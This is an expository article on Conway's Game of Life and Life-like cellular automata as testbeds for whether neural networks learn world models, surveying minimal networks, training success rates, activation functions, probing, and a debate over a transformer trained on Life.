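# Conway's Game of Life and its rule variants as a testbed for learned world models in neural networks

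## Cellular automata, world models, and why they are studied together

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update at once by the same rule. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbors. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life ("Life" from here on). The mathematician John Conway devised it by simplifying a far more complicated automaton by John von Neumann, who had been looking for a machine that could build copies of itself. Life was first published in October 1970, in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, according to the hobbyists' reference page *Conway's Game of Life*.

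Machine-learning researchers train neural networks on successive states of these grids, then check whether a network that predicts the next state well has learned the underlying rule or only something that agrees with it most of the time. They are looking for a "world model", an internal representation of the process that generates the data. This is very hard to check with text or video, because nobody can write down the process that generates them, but the whole process behind Life fits in two or three sentences. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) traces the learning of such rules by neural networks back to work by Wulff and Hertz in 1992.

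### The rule of Life

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Plus Maths' *Maths in a minute* describes the deaths as underpopulation and overpopulation. Gardner (1970) reports in *The Game of Life, Part I* that Conway settled on his rules only after long experimentation.

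Conway's grid is infinite, but experiments need a finite one, so researchers must decide what happens at the edge. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, treat every cell outside the grid as dead. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, join opposite edges of an 8 by 8 grid, so a pattern that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

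One step is easy to work by hand. Take a row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid. Only fifteen cells have any live neighbours at all, and their counts are as follows, with an asterisk on the cells that are live now:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| middle row | 1 | 1* | 2* | 1* | 1 |
| row below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two ends of the live row have one live neighbour each, so they die. The cell between them has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below it have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. No other cell changes. The horizontal row has become a vertical one, and a second step turns it back. Players call this pattern a blinker.

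Five of the fifteen cells have two live neighbours. The live one stays alive and the four dead ones stay dead, so predicting a cell's next state requires knowing its current state as well as its neighbour count.

### Eighteen situations, and how many rules there are

A cell's own state together with its count of live neighbours is its *situation*. There are two states and nine possible counts, from zero to eight, which makes 18 situations. Life is a table with one entry for each of them, where 1 stands for live and 0 for dead:

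| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dead cell becomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a live cell becomes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard shorthand for these rules lists the numbers of live neighbours at which a dead cell is born (B) and a live cell survives (S). Life is B3/S23. HighLife, B36/S23, differs only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive, and this change gives it a small pattern that copies itself.

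Along either row of the table, the output goes up and then comes down again. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) describes the rule as a strictly non-monotonic interval function. This matters because each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple bend or threshold. One unit can detect "at least two live neighbours", but a network has to combine several to detect "two or three but not four".

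Any rule that depends only on the situation is a *Life-like rule*. Each of the 18 entries in its table can independently be 0 or 1, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 Life-like rules. An *elementary rule* acts on a single row of cells and depends on a cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have 2^3 = 8 arrangements, so there are 2^8 = 256 elementary rules. If a rule may depend on the exact arrangement of the whole 3 by 3 block and not just on a count, its table has 2^9 = 512 entries, one for each *neighbourhood pattern*, and there are 2^512 such rules, or about 10^154. In general, M states and a neighbourhood of D cells (including the cell itself) give M^D patterns and M^(M^D) rules (Gilpin, 2018, *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*).

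Every Life-like rule is also one of the 2^512 rules, but many of its table entries must be equal because the outcome depends only on the cell's state and its number of live neighbours. The situation "dead with three live neighbours" covers 56 neighbourhood patterns, the number of ways to choose three cells out of eight, while "dead with eight live neighbours" covers only one. On a random grid with half its cells live, a given cell is in the first situation about 11 per cent of the time and in the second about 0.2 per cent. Some situations therefore rarely appear in the data, and a network can get them wrong with almost no effect on its average score.

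### Three senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out before proposing one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping uses, one about understanding and one about prediction. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the label conflates a predictor, a representation and a causal mechanism. A division close to theirs works well for a network that has learned a cellular automaton.

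In the *predictive* sense, a network has a world model if its predictions are right. How right they are is a matter of degree and depends heavily on the measure. *Cell accuracy* is the share of predicted cells that are correct. A *rollout* is a prediction of several steps in which the network's own output becomes its next input, and *rollout accuracy* is the share of rollouts without a single wrong cell. Guo and Liu's networks predict eight frames of 64 cells, 512 cells in all. A network that got each cell right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, would have a rollout accuracy of only about 60 per cent (0.999^512).

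In the *representational* sense, a network has a world model if its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) contain the quantities that matter in that world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this formally. Let W be the world, α the observation that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that computes the activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, recovers from them a simplified description φ of the world, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w in W. The function g must be simple because an arbitrarily complicated one could compute φ(w) itself, and its success would then be little evidence that the network had done so.

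The *mechanistic* sense requires the network's internal steps to carry out the rule, leading from a neighbourhood to the correct next state for every entry of the table, however rare. A *circuit* is a set of network parts that together perform an identifiable computation of this kind. Occasionally, researchers can read a circuit directly from the network. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) trained a network made of logic gates on Life. The network learned the rule perfectly with 336 active gates out of a possible 3,199, which form a wiring diagram from the 3 by 3 block to the next state of its centre. On a larger grid than the one used in training, the network correctly reproduced the movement of gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid.

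A system can have a world model in one of these senses and not in another. Li and Viégas's group does not infer a world model from perfect accuracy, and gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions from a stored list of move sequences. The equivalent for Life would be a list of whole grids and their successors. On an 8 by 8 board, that list would have 2^64 entries, so a network could store only part of it and would fail on any grid outside that part.

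A list of the 512 neighbourhood patterns, by contrast, is the rule itself, written out at length. Gilpin shows that a network can represent a cellular automaton in several ways: by comparing each neighbourhood with stored templates, by narrowing the possibilities layer by layer as in a tree search, or, in the case of Life, by counting neighbours. The mechanistic sense therefore does not single out one algorithm. Readable content can also mislead, because in a network with one unit per template, a weighted sum of those units gives the exact neighbour count even though no step in the network computes it.

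A network can also represent its world but make little use of that representation. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed names of fruits on the nodes of a small grid and gave language models a random walk over it, written as a list of names. The models then had to name the node two steps to the right of a given one. Worked examples from other grids improved the answers. The grid's layout was about equally readable from the activations with and without those examples, so the examples apparently improved the models' use of the layout. Matsutani and colleagues therefore speak of a world model only where a property of the world can be recovered from the activations and those activations contribute causally to the prediction. This is stricter than the representational sense, but meeting it does not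 show that a network carries out the whole rule.

### Network parts and the tools for looking inside

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error of the output. Most experiments on Life use one of two kinds of layer.

A *convolution* applies the same small block of weights at every position of a grid. A 3 by 3 convolution covers exactly the neighbourhood that Life's rule depends on, and the rule is also the same at every position. With a weight of 1 on each of the eight neighbours and 0 on the centre, the convolution outputs the number of live neighbours. Further layers that act on each cell separately (1 by 1 convolutions) can then turn the cell's current state and this count into its next state. *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021)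 describes the same two stages, one that counts neighbours and one that maps the count to an outcome.

*Attention* is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, and for a cellular automaton each token can be one cell in one frame. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value it receives. Attention therefore looks up information by content, so a cell can in principle retrieve the outcome of an earlier cell that was in the same situation, however far back in the sequence. Unlike a convolution, attention has no built-in preference for nearby cells.

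It also compares tokens by content, regardless of position, so designers have to supply *token positions* separately, for instance as extra numbers added to each token. When an 8 by 8 grid is read row by row, the cell to the right of a given cell is one token later, and the cell below it is eight tokens later. After the last cell in a row, the next token is the first cell of the row below, on the opposite side of the grid. A transformer has to learn from the position information which tokens are neighbours, while a convolution has this built in.

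Researchers use *probes* to find out what information a trained network contains. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain that quantity in an accessible form. Matsutani and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to project each node's activations into two dimensions (four for one layout) so that connected nodes landed close together. When they replaced the activations with random numbers as a baseline, the probe did no better than chance.

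A probe can succeed even if the rest of the network doesn't use the quantity it finds. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses it by changing activations and observing the output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when experimenters held this unit at one value and negative text when they held it at the other. *Ablation* is an intervention that removes or masks part of a network to see what the output loses. It needs a comparison, because almost any damage makes a network somewhat worse. Matsutani and colleagues therefore erased the directions in which their probe had found the layout of the grid, erased the same number of random directions in a separate run, and compared the results.

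### Why researchers choose these worlds

Researchers study world models with cellular automata mainly because they know the automaton's rule exactly. Guo and Liu note that generative models often predict well without recovering the process behind the data, and that such failures are hard to analyse when that process is unknown. A cellular automaton has a right answer for every grid, including grids that would not come up by chance.

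Cellular automata can generate unlimited data with little computation. Guo and Liu's simulator regenerates every training example from a seed number and an index, so they do not have to store a training set. Gilpin could use a fresh validation set for each round of tuning.

The table is also small enough to check in full. Gilpin trained on batches of 500 random images of 10 by 10 cells, which show each of the 512 neighbourhood patterns roughly a hundred times. He notes that perfect accuracy on new images is therefore not evidence of generalization, because the training data already contained every possible input to the rule. If an entry of an arbitrary rule were missing from the training data, a network could only guess it, because the other entries carry no information about it. A demanding test has to hold back something else, such as entire rules. Guo and Liu split the 262,144 Life-like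 rules in half and used one half only for testing. On such a *held-out rule*, the network has to infer the table from the frames it is given, and researchers can check whether each situation it needs is *covered*, meaning that its outcome has already appeared in those frames.

Finally, researchers can change the rule one entry at a time and leave everything else alone. They can't do anything comparable with the grammar of a language or the physics of a filmed street. Gilpin began with the rule that sends every pattern to dead, switched randomly chosen entries to live one after another until all 512 were live, and did this from five starting points. This gave him a graded series of 2,560 rules.

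Still, the behaviour of these grids is complex enough that people have built logic gates, counters and Turing machines out of Life patterns. Whether a finding about such a grid also holds for networks trained on text or video is a separate, harder question.

### What there is to find when nothing is hidden

A network trained on Life receives the complete grid as input, whereas one trained on the board game Othello, the other well-known testbed of this kind, receives only a list of moves and never sees the board. Finding the grid represented inside a Life network would therefore reveal nothing new. Researchers can instead look for representations of the neighbour count, the next state and, when the network handles several rules, the current rule.

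How much a probe result shows about a world model depends on two conditions from Li and colleagues. They call a world model *learned* only if a function as simple as the probe could not compute it directly from the input, and *emergent* only if such a function could not compute it from the output. The neighbour count fails the first condition when the probe is linear, because the count is a sum of eight input cells and a linear probe could recover it from the raw grid. A probe for "exactly three live neighbours" is more informative, because no single weighted sum with a threshold can identify that case. A linear probe on the input cannot recover the next state either, but the network has to output that state, so it must appear somewhere. The more informative finding is where in the network it first appears and what it is computed from.

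The identity of the rule comes closest to meeting both conditions. If a network has been trained only on Life, the rule is a constant built into the weights, and a probe has nothing to distinguish. But if a network receives a few frames from an unfamiliar Life-like rule, the rule is an 18-bit quantity that does not appear explicitly in the input. The network can infer it only by matching situations with the outcomes that followed. A probe still needs a baseline, because crude statistics partly reveal the rule. Under some rules, for example, nearly every cell soon dies, and a sum over the raw frames would be enough to detect that.

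## Convolutional networks that can express Life but seldom learn it

A network can *express* a rule if some setting of its weights computes that rule, and it can *learn* the rule if training from random weights reaches such a setting. A few dozen weights are enough to express Life, but networks of that size seldom learn it with standard methods.

### How small a sufficient network is

Let n be the number of a cell's live neighbours, from 0 to 8, let c be the cell's own state (1 for live, 0 for dead), and let x = 2n + c. Each of the 18 combinations of n and c gives a different whole number x from 0 to 17. The cell's next state is live exactly when x is 5 (a live cell with two live neighbours), 6 (a dead cell with three) or 7 (a live cell with three).

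A network can pick out this interval with *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU is a common choice of *activation function*, the bend that a unit applies to its weighted sum: relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Four of them suffice:

f(x) = relu(x − 4) − relu(x − 5) − relu(x − 7) + relu(x − 8)

| x | 4 or less | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x − 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
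| −relu(x − 5) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| −relu(x − 7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| relu(x − 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When x is 8 or more, the four terms sum to zero, because (x − 4) − (x − 5) − (x − 7) + (x − 8) = 0. A convolutional network can compute x with a 3 by 3 filter that has weight 2 on each neighbour and 1 on the centre. Four copies of that filter, each with a different constant added, followed by one 1 by 1 convolution, give f.

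Springer and Kenyon, in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, use only two filters in the first layer. One computes relu(n + c − 2) and the other relu(n + c/10 − 3), where n is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The next layer subtracts ten times the second result from the first and applies another ReLU. A dead cell with three live neighbours gives 1 − 0 = 1, a live cell with two gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a live cell with three gives 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1. With four or more live neighbours, the difference is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. A last layer with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) pushes the result close to 0 or 1. The network has 25 weights and biases in total.

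The second ReLU allows this saving because the terms no longer have to cancel exactly. The same method works on x. The expression relu(relu(x − 4) − 4 relu(x − 7)) equals 1, 2 and 3 at x = 5, 6 and 7 and 0 at every other integer, so the 2n + c construction also fits into Springer and Kenyon's 25 numbers. They call their network minimal only among ordinary feedforward networks with ReLUs. One of their reviewers pointed out a smaller network with a single filter and a less common activation function.

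A single filter followed by a threshold cannot express Life, however it is trained. For a dead cell, the filter's average output over all arrangements of k live neighbours changes linearly with k, so the average at k = 3 lies exactly halfway between the averages at 2 and 4. The threshold therefore cannot put every arrangement of three on one side and every arrangement of two or four on the other, as Life requires.

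Gilpin's construction uses a separate filter for each template, or exact pattern of live and dead cells, and works for any rule on the 3 by 3 block. The filter for a template with k live cells can have weight 1 on those cells and −1 on the rest. Its output is k on an exact match and drops by 1 for each cell that differs, so after subtracting k − 1, a ReLU gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the outputs for the templates that lead to a live cell. Life has 140 of these templates (56 for births and 84 for survivals), whereas Springer and Kenyon's network needs only two filters because Life depends on how many neighbors are live, not on which ones.

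### Springer and Kenyon's experiment

Springer and Kenyon tested how often training finds a solution that is known to exist. They built networks that varied in width and in the number of steps to predict, from one to five. Each network took a starting board and had to output the board that many steps later. For each step, it had one layer of 3 by 3 filters and one layer of 1 by 1 filters. At width 1, the minimum, these layers had two filters and one filter respectively, and at width m they had m times as many.

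Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks per setting, with widths up to 24. Each network started from random weights and trained on a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. For each board, the program drew a density between 0 and 1, then made each cell live with that probability. A network counted as successful only if its predictions were perfect. This strict criterion matters because a network that always predicts "dead" would still get about 86 per cent of cells right on such boards (ignoring edge effects), and some of the failed networks ended up doing this.

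Three of the 64 minimal one-step networks succeeded (4.7 per cent), and no minimal network learned to predict two or more steps. More than half of the networks succeeded at one step once the width reached 3, and at two steps once it reached 4. By the stated layout, those widths require 85 trainable parameters instead of 25 for one step, and 453 instead of 48 for two. For three, four and five steps, no more than half succeeded even at width 24, although a three-step network of that width has nearly 25,000 parameters and 71 would be enough. More steps were not always harder, since wide networks did better at four steps than at three, and Springer and Kenyon could only guess why.

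They interpret these results using the *lottery ticket hypothesis* of Frankle and Carbin, which holds that a large network succeeds because one of its many small subnetworks happens to have starting weights from which training quickly reaches a solution. A rough calculation is compatible with this. A one-step network of width 3 has six filters, which form 15 pairs. If each pair had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 51 per cent of the time. The pairs are not independent, however, because they share filters and train together, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

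To test sensitivity, Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a minimal network that had succeeded, changed them slightly and trained again, 128 times for each kind of change. Flipping the sign of one random weight made training fail about 20 per cent of the time, and four to six flips brought success below one half. Adding random noise of at most 0.25 to every weight caused failure in about 36 per cent of runs. They present this as fragility, which is fair for such small changes, but the altered starting points still succeeded far more often than fresh random ones, which succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. Good starting points therefore seem to have other good ones near them. When they flipped one sign in the *finished* solution instead, about 90 per cent of the networks failed to recover with further training.

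The density of live cells in the training boards also affected success. When all boards had the same density, the minimal network did best at 0.35, where it succeeded 14 per cent of the time, about double the rate at 0.40 and triple the rate at 0.30. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best density is the one that leaves the most cells live after one step, which they put at about 0.38, because such boards contain many cells with exactly two or three live neighbours. On a grid without edges and with density p, the share of cells live after one step is 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p), which peaks at 37 per cent near p = 0.36. This peak is close to the best training density, but the share is still 34 per cent at 0.30 and 36 per cent at 0.40, and such small differences can hardly explain a doubling or tripling of the success rate. With success rates this low, chance could also account for some of the advantage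 at 0.35.

### Several steps do not require the one-step rule

Springer and Kenyon argue that a network of their design has to learn the underlying rule to predict several steps, since each of its stages processes only 3 by 3 blocks. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, disagrees because the stages have separate weights and nothing forces them all to compute the same function. A network could correctly predict the board two steps ahead without either stage computing Life's rule, so the design does not guarantee that the one-step rule can be read out of the network.

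Elser also points out that the one-step problem is trivial without a neural network, because one can compare two successive boards and record the outcome of every neighbourhood pattern. For a rule with k input cells, a random board of the order of k × 2^k cells contains all the patterns. Life needs about 4,600 cells, whereas each of Springer and Kenyon's networks was trained on around a billion.

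When the intermediate steps are hidden, Elser replaces gradient descent, the usual training method, with a search for values that satisfy two sets of constraints. The first set requires each cell at each step to agree with its own copy of the rule table. The second requires all copies of the table to be identical, along with all copies of each cell's state. The algorithm alternates between the two sets until it finds values that satisfy both. It often wanders for thousands of iterations and then settles abruptly.

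Given one row of 30 cells and the same row five steps later, the method recovered elementary Rules 30 and 110, along with the four rows in between. Rule 110 took about 16 times as long as Rule 30. Elser extended the method to rules with six input cells, of which there are 2^64, too many to try one by one. All of these automata are one-dimensional, so the results do not carry over directly to Life. They show that a single pair of observations can be enough to determine the rule, provided the learner is built to apply the same rule at every step.

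### What depth did in Gilpin's networks

Gilpin trained much larger networks, with one 3 by 3 convolution followed by many layers that act on each cell separately. These networks learned arbitrary rules on the 3 by 3 block. When the layers were wide, repeated training runs followed nearly the same course, and the random initial weights, which determined the outcome of most of Springer and Kenyon's small runs, had little effect.

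Gilpin's finding about depth concerns how trained networks use their layers. When he trained networks on rules with simple tables, different layers specialised in different parts of the task. Complicated tables led to shallower representations, with less division of labour. Later authors have cited his work as evidence that networks need depth to learn such rules. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics*, by Tashin Ahmed and Tyrell Davis, describes Gilpin as having needed 11 layers for reliable training, but he does not claim this.

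### Learning the local update directly

Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues reported no difficulty with Life in *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019), a year before Springer and Kenyon's paper. They turned Life into a one-player game in which the player may flip one cell per turn and tries to keep as many cells alive as possible. To plan ahead, the program playing the game needs a *forward model*, which predicts the next board, and it has to learn this model from observation.

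The study compared two ways of posing the problem. A whole-board learner gets one example from each observed step of a 30 by 30 grid, with 900 inputs and 900 outputs. A local learner gets 900 examples from the same step, each with nine inputs and one output. A program that stored every pattern it had seen, and predicted "dead" for all others, had a perfect model after 20 steps. A decision tree, which can generalise to patterns it has not seen, needed fewer. After one step, its model was good enough for the planner to reach about 80 per cent of the score it got with a perfect model. A neural network with one hidden layer also learned the local rule perfectly.

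The whole-board learner was an autoencoder, a network that squeezes the board through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. It reached high accuracy on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 after 100,000 steps, though training was unstable. It failed on 30 by 30 grids, where the middle layer would have to distinguish 2^900 possible boards. Lucas and colleagues suspect the network was learning to memorise boards rather than apply the local rule. They describe these trials as preliminary.

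A 3 by 3 convolution applied to a board of 1,024 cells in effect learns from 1,024 local examples, which explains why the local learners needed so little data and the autoencoder so much. But locality alone does not solve the problem, because Springer and Kenyon's networks were also local, and those with the minimum number of filters usually got stuck.

A local model also predicts well only if each cell's neighborhood contains enough information to determine its next state. Lucas and colleagues tried the same method on two arcade games, *Aliens* and *Missile Command*, and the resulting players were no better than random ones. In *Aliens*, for instance, a 3 by 3 patch of the current screen does not show whether an alien is moving left or right.

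### A purpose-made training board

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, kept the networks minimal and changed the training data. They designed one 64-by-64 board by filling a quarter of it with patterns they considered informative and reflecting that quarter horizontally and vertically. They intended the symmetry to push the filters towards treating all neighbours alike, as Life does. For comparison, they trained other networks on random boards with 38 per cent of cells live, using a new board at every iteration.

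Their networks had 23 trainable numbers per step, because they dropped the final sigmoid layer. They tried two activation functions after the first layer, ReLU and *tanh*, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. For two-step prediction they either applied the same one-step network twice or chained two networks with separate weights. They ran ten training algorithms 100 times in each condition and required perfect accuracy on 100 random test boards. With Adam, the algorithm that Springer and Kenyon had also used, the success rates in per cent were as follows:

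| | ReLU, random boards | ReLU, designed board | tanh, random boards | tanh, designed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 24 | 25 | 89 | 96 |
| two steps, same weights twice | 8 | 25 | 44 | 81 |
| two steps, separate weights | 2 | 2 | 15 | 68 |

For one step, the designed board made little difference with Adam, and the tanh networks did worse on it with two of the other algorithms. For two steps, the designed board helped a great deal, except in the ReLU networks with separate weights. No minimal network learned three or more steps under any condition.

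The paper is about data, but two other comparisons in its table are at least as informative. On random boards, replacing ReLU with tanh raised one-step success from 24 to 89 per cent, a much larger gain than the designed board produced. Using the same weights for both steps, which builds in the assumption Elser's method relies on, roughly tripled or quadrupled success on random boards.

Even the 24 per cent in the first cell is about five times Springer and Kenyon's figure for a nearly identical network. Bibin and Dereventsov used a different output layer and error measure, boards of a favourable density, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) chosen separately for each condition. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

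### Changing the activation function

Ahmed and Davis (June 2026) tested ten activation functions in Springer and Kenyon's one-step layout at minimal width. The most successful was a quadratic, w₀ + w₁z + w₂z², whose three coefficients the network learns along with its weights. They call the result PolyKAN, after *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, which learn the shape of their activation functions instead of the weights between fixed ones.

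A quadratic suits this rule because the next state is live exactly when x = 2n + c is within 1 of 6, that is, when (x − 6)² ≤ 1. The expression 1.5 − (x − 6)² is therefore positive for the three combinations of n and c that produce a live cell and negative for the other fifteen. One filter followed by one quadratic can compute the rule, whereas a ReLU network has to build the rise and fall from separate linear pieces.

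PolyKAN succeeded in all 128 training runs, with 34 trainable numbers. It also succeeded in all 128 when Ahmed and Davis froze the weights of the 1 by 1 layers, leaving 29 (the 3 by 3 filters and the coefficients of the polynomials). When they froze the coefficients instead, success fell to 78 per cent. The results for the other functions, from 16 runs each except for PReLU, were:

| Activation function | Success rate |
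|---|---|
| PReLU (a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs), 128 runs | 97% |
| Square | 94% |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 94% |
| Root-square (absolute value) | 50% |
| Leaky ReLU (a fixed slope for negative inputs) | 25% |
| CELU (another relative of ReLU) | 6% |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU | 0% |

None of the 16 ReLU runs succeeded, which is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's results. If the true success rate were 4.7 per cent, all 16 runs would fail nearly half the time.

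Ahmed and Davis suspected that ReLU does badly because it never decreases, while Life's rule rises and then falls. They also suggested that smoothness helps. PReLU learned Life almost every time, which complicates both explanations, because it has a sharp corner and starts out as a function that only increases. Even with its slope fixed at 0.25, it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. Another possible cause is that ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a unit stuck there gets no gradient, but none of their experiments isolates this effect.

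The tanh result conflicts with Bibin and Dereventsov's, with 0 per cent success in one study and 89 per cent in the other. Ahmed and Davis applied tanh after both hidden layers and added a sigmoid at the end, while Bibin and Dereventsov used it only after the first layer and put a ReLU after the second. Ahmed and Davis also used a learning rate of 0.001 for every function, whereas Bibin and Dereventsov had settled on 0.03 for this case. Some of the low scores in the table may therefore reflect the combination of function and training settings, and tuning the learning rate separately for each function could change the ranking.

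PolyKAN was also less sensitive to the density of the boards. It succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities but failed in every run at 0.95, where hardly any cell is live after one step. Its success rate dipped slightly at 0.30 and 0.35, close to the density that had worked best for Springer and Kenyon's ReLU networks. The best training data apparently depend on the network as well as on the rule.

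Other building blocks work too, as the logic-gate network in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* showed.

### What a failed training run is evidence of

An architecture can fail to learn a rule in 64 out of 64 training runs and still be able to represent it. Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks for two to five steps never learned their task, yet stacked copies of the hand-set one-step network solve it exactly. One working set of weights, whether set by hand or found by training, is enough to show that an architecture can represent a rule, but showing that it cannot requires a proof, such as the averaging argument against a single filter and threshold.

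A success rate depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights, the algorithm, the learning rate and the data. With Adam, the rate for minimal one-step ReLU networks ranged from about 5 to 25 per cent, depending on such choices. A small ReLU network trained in Springer and Kenyon's way will therefore probably fail to learn Life, even if it can express the rules.

The designed board and the favourable density did not change the function each unit computes, so their success shows that better data can help the same kind of network. Quadratic units compute a different function, and their success shows that the choice of unit can make Life easy to learn. It does not show that a minimal ReLU network would learn reliably with the right training method. No minimal ReLU network learned reliably in these studies, and the best result for one-step prediction was 29 per cent, on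 Bibin and Dereventsov's designed board with a training algorithm other than Adam.

When a larger network fails on rules it has never seen, the failure could also come from either what the network can express or what training led it to compute. For Life itself, researchers can at least check a one-step network completely. Lucas and colleagues ran all 512 neighbourhood patterns through their learned models and tabulated the outputs, which shows every pattern a model gets wrong.

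## Reading the inside of networks trained on Life alone

Lucas and colleagues could check their models with 512 patterns because each model took only nine cells as input. A transformer takes the whole grid, so its prediction for a cell may depend on cells far away, and it could get the same pattern right on one board and wrong on another. In May 2025, users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued over whether one such transformer had really learned Life, in a thread mirrored on the reader site frontpage.

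### A transformer that averages neighbours

The model's author, who posts on Hacker News as montebicyclelo, had described it in a blog post. Each cell of the board is one token with its own learned position code, and the model predicts the next state of every cell. The boards were randomly generated, and their opposite edges join. Training succeeded on boards up to 16 by 16. It counted as complete once the model had predicted 1,024 training batches without an error and then run 100 games of 100 steps perfectly.

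On a board of 256 cells, attention produces a 256 by 256 table of weights, the *attention matrix*. Each row shows how much of every cell's value one cell receives, and its weights add up to 1. The weights were random at the start of training, but in the trained model they formed stripes parallel to the diagonal. Attention to a cell's neighbours produces such stripes because, when the board is read row by row, the neighbours lie 1, 15, 16 and 17 tokens before and after the cell (except where the board wraps round).

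Suppose attention gives a weight of 1/9 to each of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block centred on a given cell, and 0 to all others. If a live cell has the value 1 and a dead cell 0, attention then outputs s/9, where s is the number of live cells in the block, including the centre. This is the same as a 3 by 3 convolution with every weight equal to 1/9. A cell is live at the next step exactly when s is 3, or when s is 4 and the cell is already live. The rest of the network can therefore compute the cell's next state from just s and its current state.

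According to the author, attention in the trained model averages the block, and a classifier turns each token into a next state. The learned matrix closely resembled one computed by hand for exact neighbour averaging. Linear probes could also recover the neighbour count and the previous state from each token after the attention layer.

These probes read one token at a time, not the whole board. Before attention, a token contains only its own cell's state and position, so if the count is readable there afterwards, attention must have brought it in. This is good evidence of where the information went, but not of how the classifier used it.

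One commenter noticed that the model's error barely fell for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The author replied that training was very sensitive to the random starting weights and other settings, and guessed that the model struggled to find the averaging pattern but progressed quickly once parts of it were in place.

### What the attention matrix leaves open

The blog post claimed that the model was not a statistical one that predicts the most likely next state. A commenter, constantcrying, objected that the post did not establish this. The attention matrix does not contain all the learned weights, and if its shape proved that the model computed Life, testing the model on 100 games would have been unnecessary.

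The objection is sound. A transformer trained on HighLife, or on any other Life-like rule, could have the same attention matrix as one trained on Life, because all these rules need the same neighbour count. The matrix shows which cells the model gathers, and the classifier determines which rule it applies to them.

The author answered that a model could hardly be right about so many unfamiliar boards without computing Life. Springer had set a stricter standard in an interview for TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020), saying that a network that fails even once has not learned the rules. A run of successes can only limit how common errors are likely to be. If a network makes no errors in 100 random games, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would make an error in fewer than about 3 in 100 such games. The author later raised the test to 10,000 games, a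 million steps in all, which lowers the limit to about 3 in 10,000.

Other commenters complained that the model works only on boards of the size used in training. Because every cell has its own learned position code, a larger board would contain cells without one, and on a smaller board the model would treat the wrong cells as neighbours across the edge. One commenter suggested encoding the offset between two cells instead of each cell's position. Berkovich and Buehler (2024) had already presented *LifeGPT*, a transformer they describe as topology-agnostic, meaning that the shape of the grid is not built into it. The fixed size limits what the model learned, but it does not imply that the model memorised boards, since it predicted new ones correctly.

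### Why 512 patterns may not be enough

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed running the model on every possible 3 by 3 pattern. He argued that a small numerical error might spoil a single case, which random games could miss but testing all of them would catch.

Random games probably cover the patterns well. If half the cells on the starting boards are live, 100 boards of 256 cells contain each of the 512 patterns about 50 times on average, and 10,000 boards about 5,000 times. A model that always got some pattern wrong would almost certainly have failed. But the games cover only a tiny share of the possible surroundings of each pattern, and testing each of the 512 patterns on a single background would cover even less.

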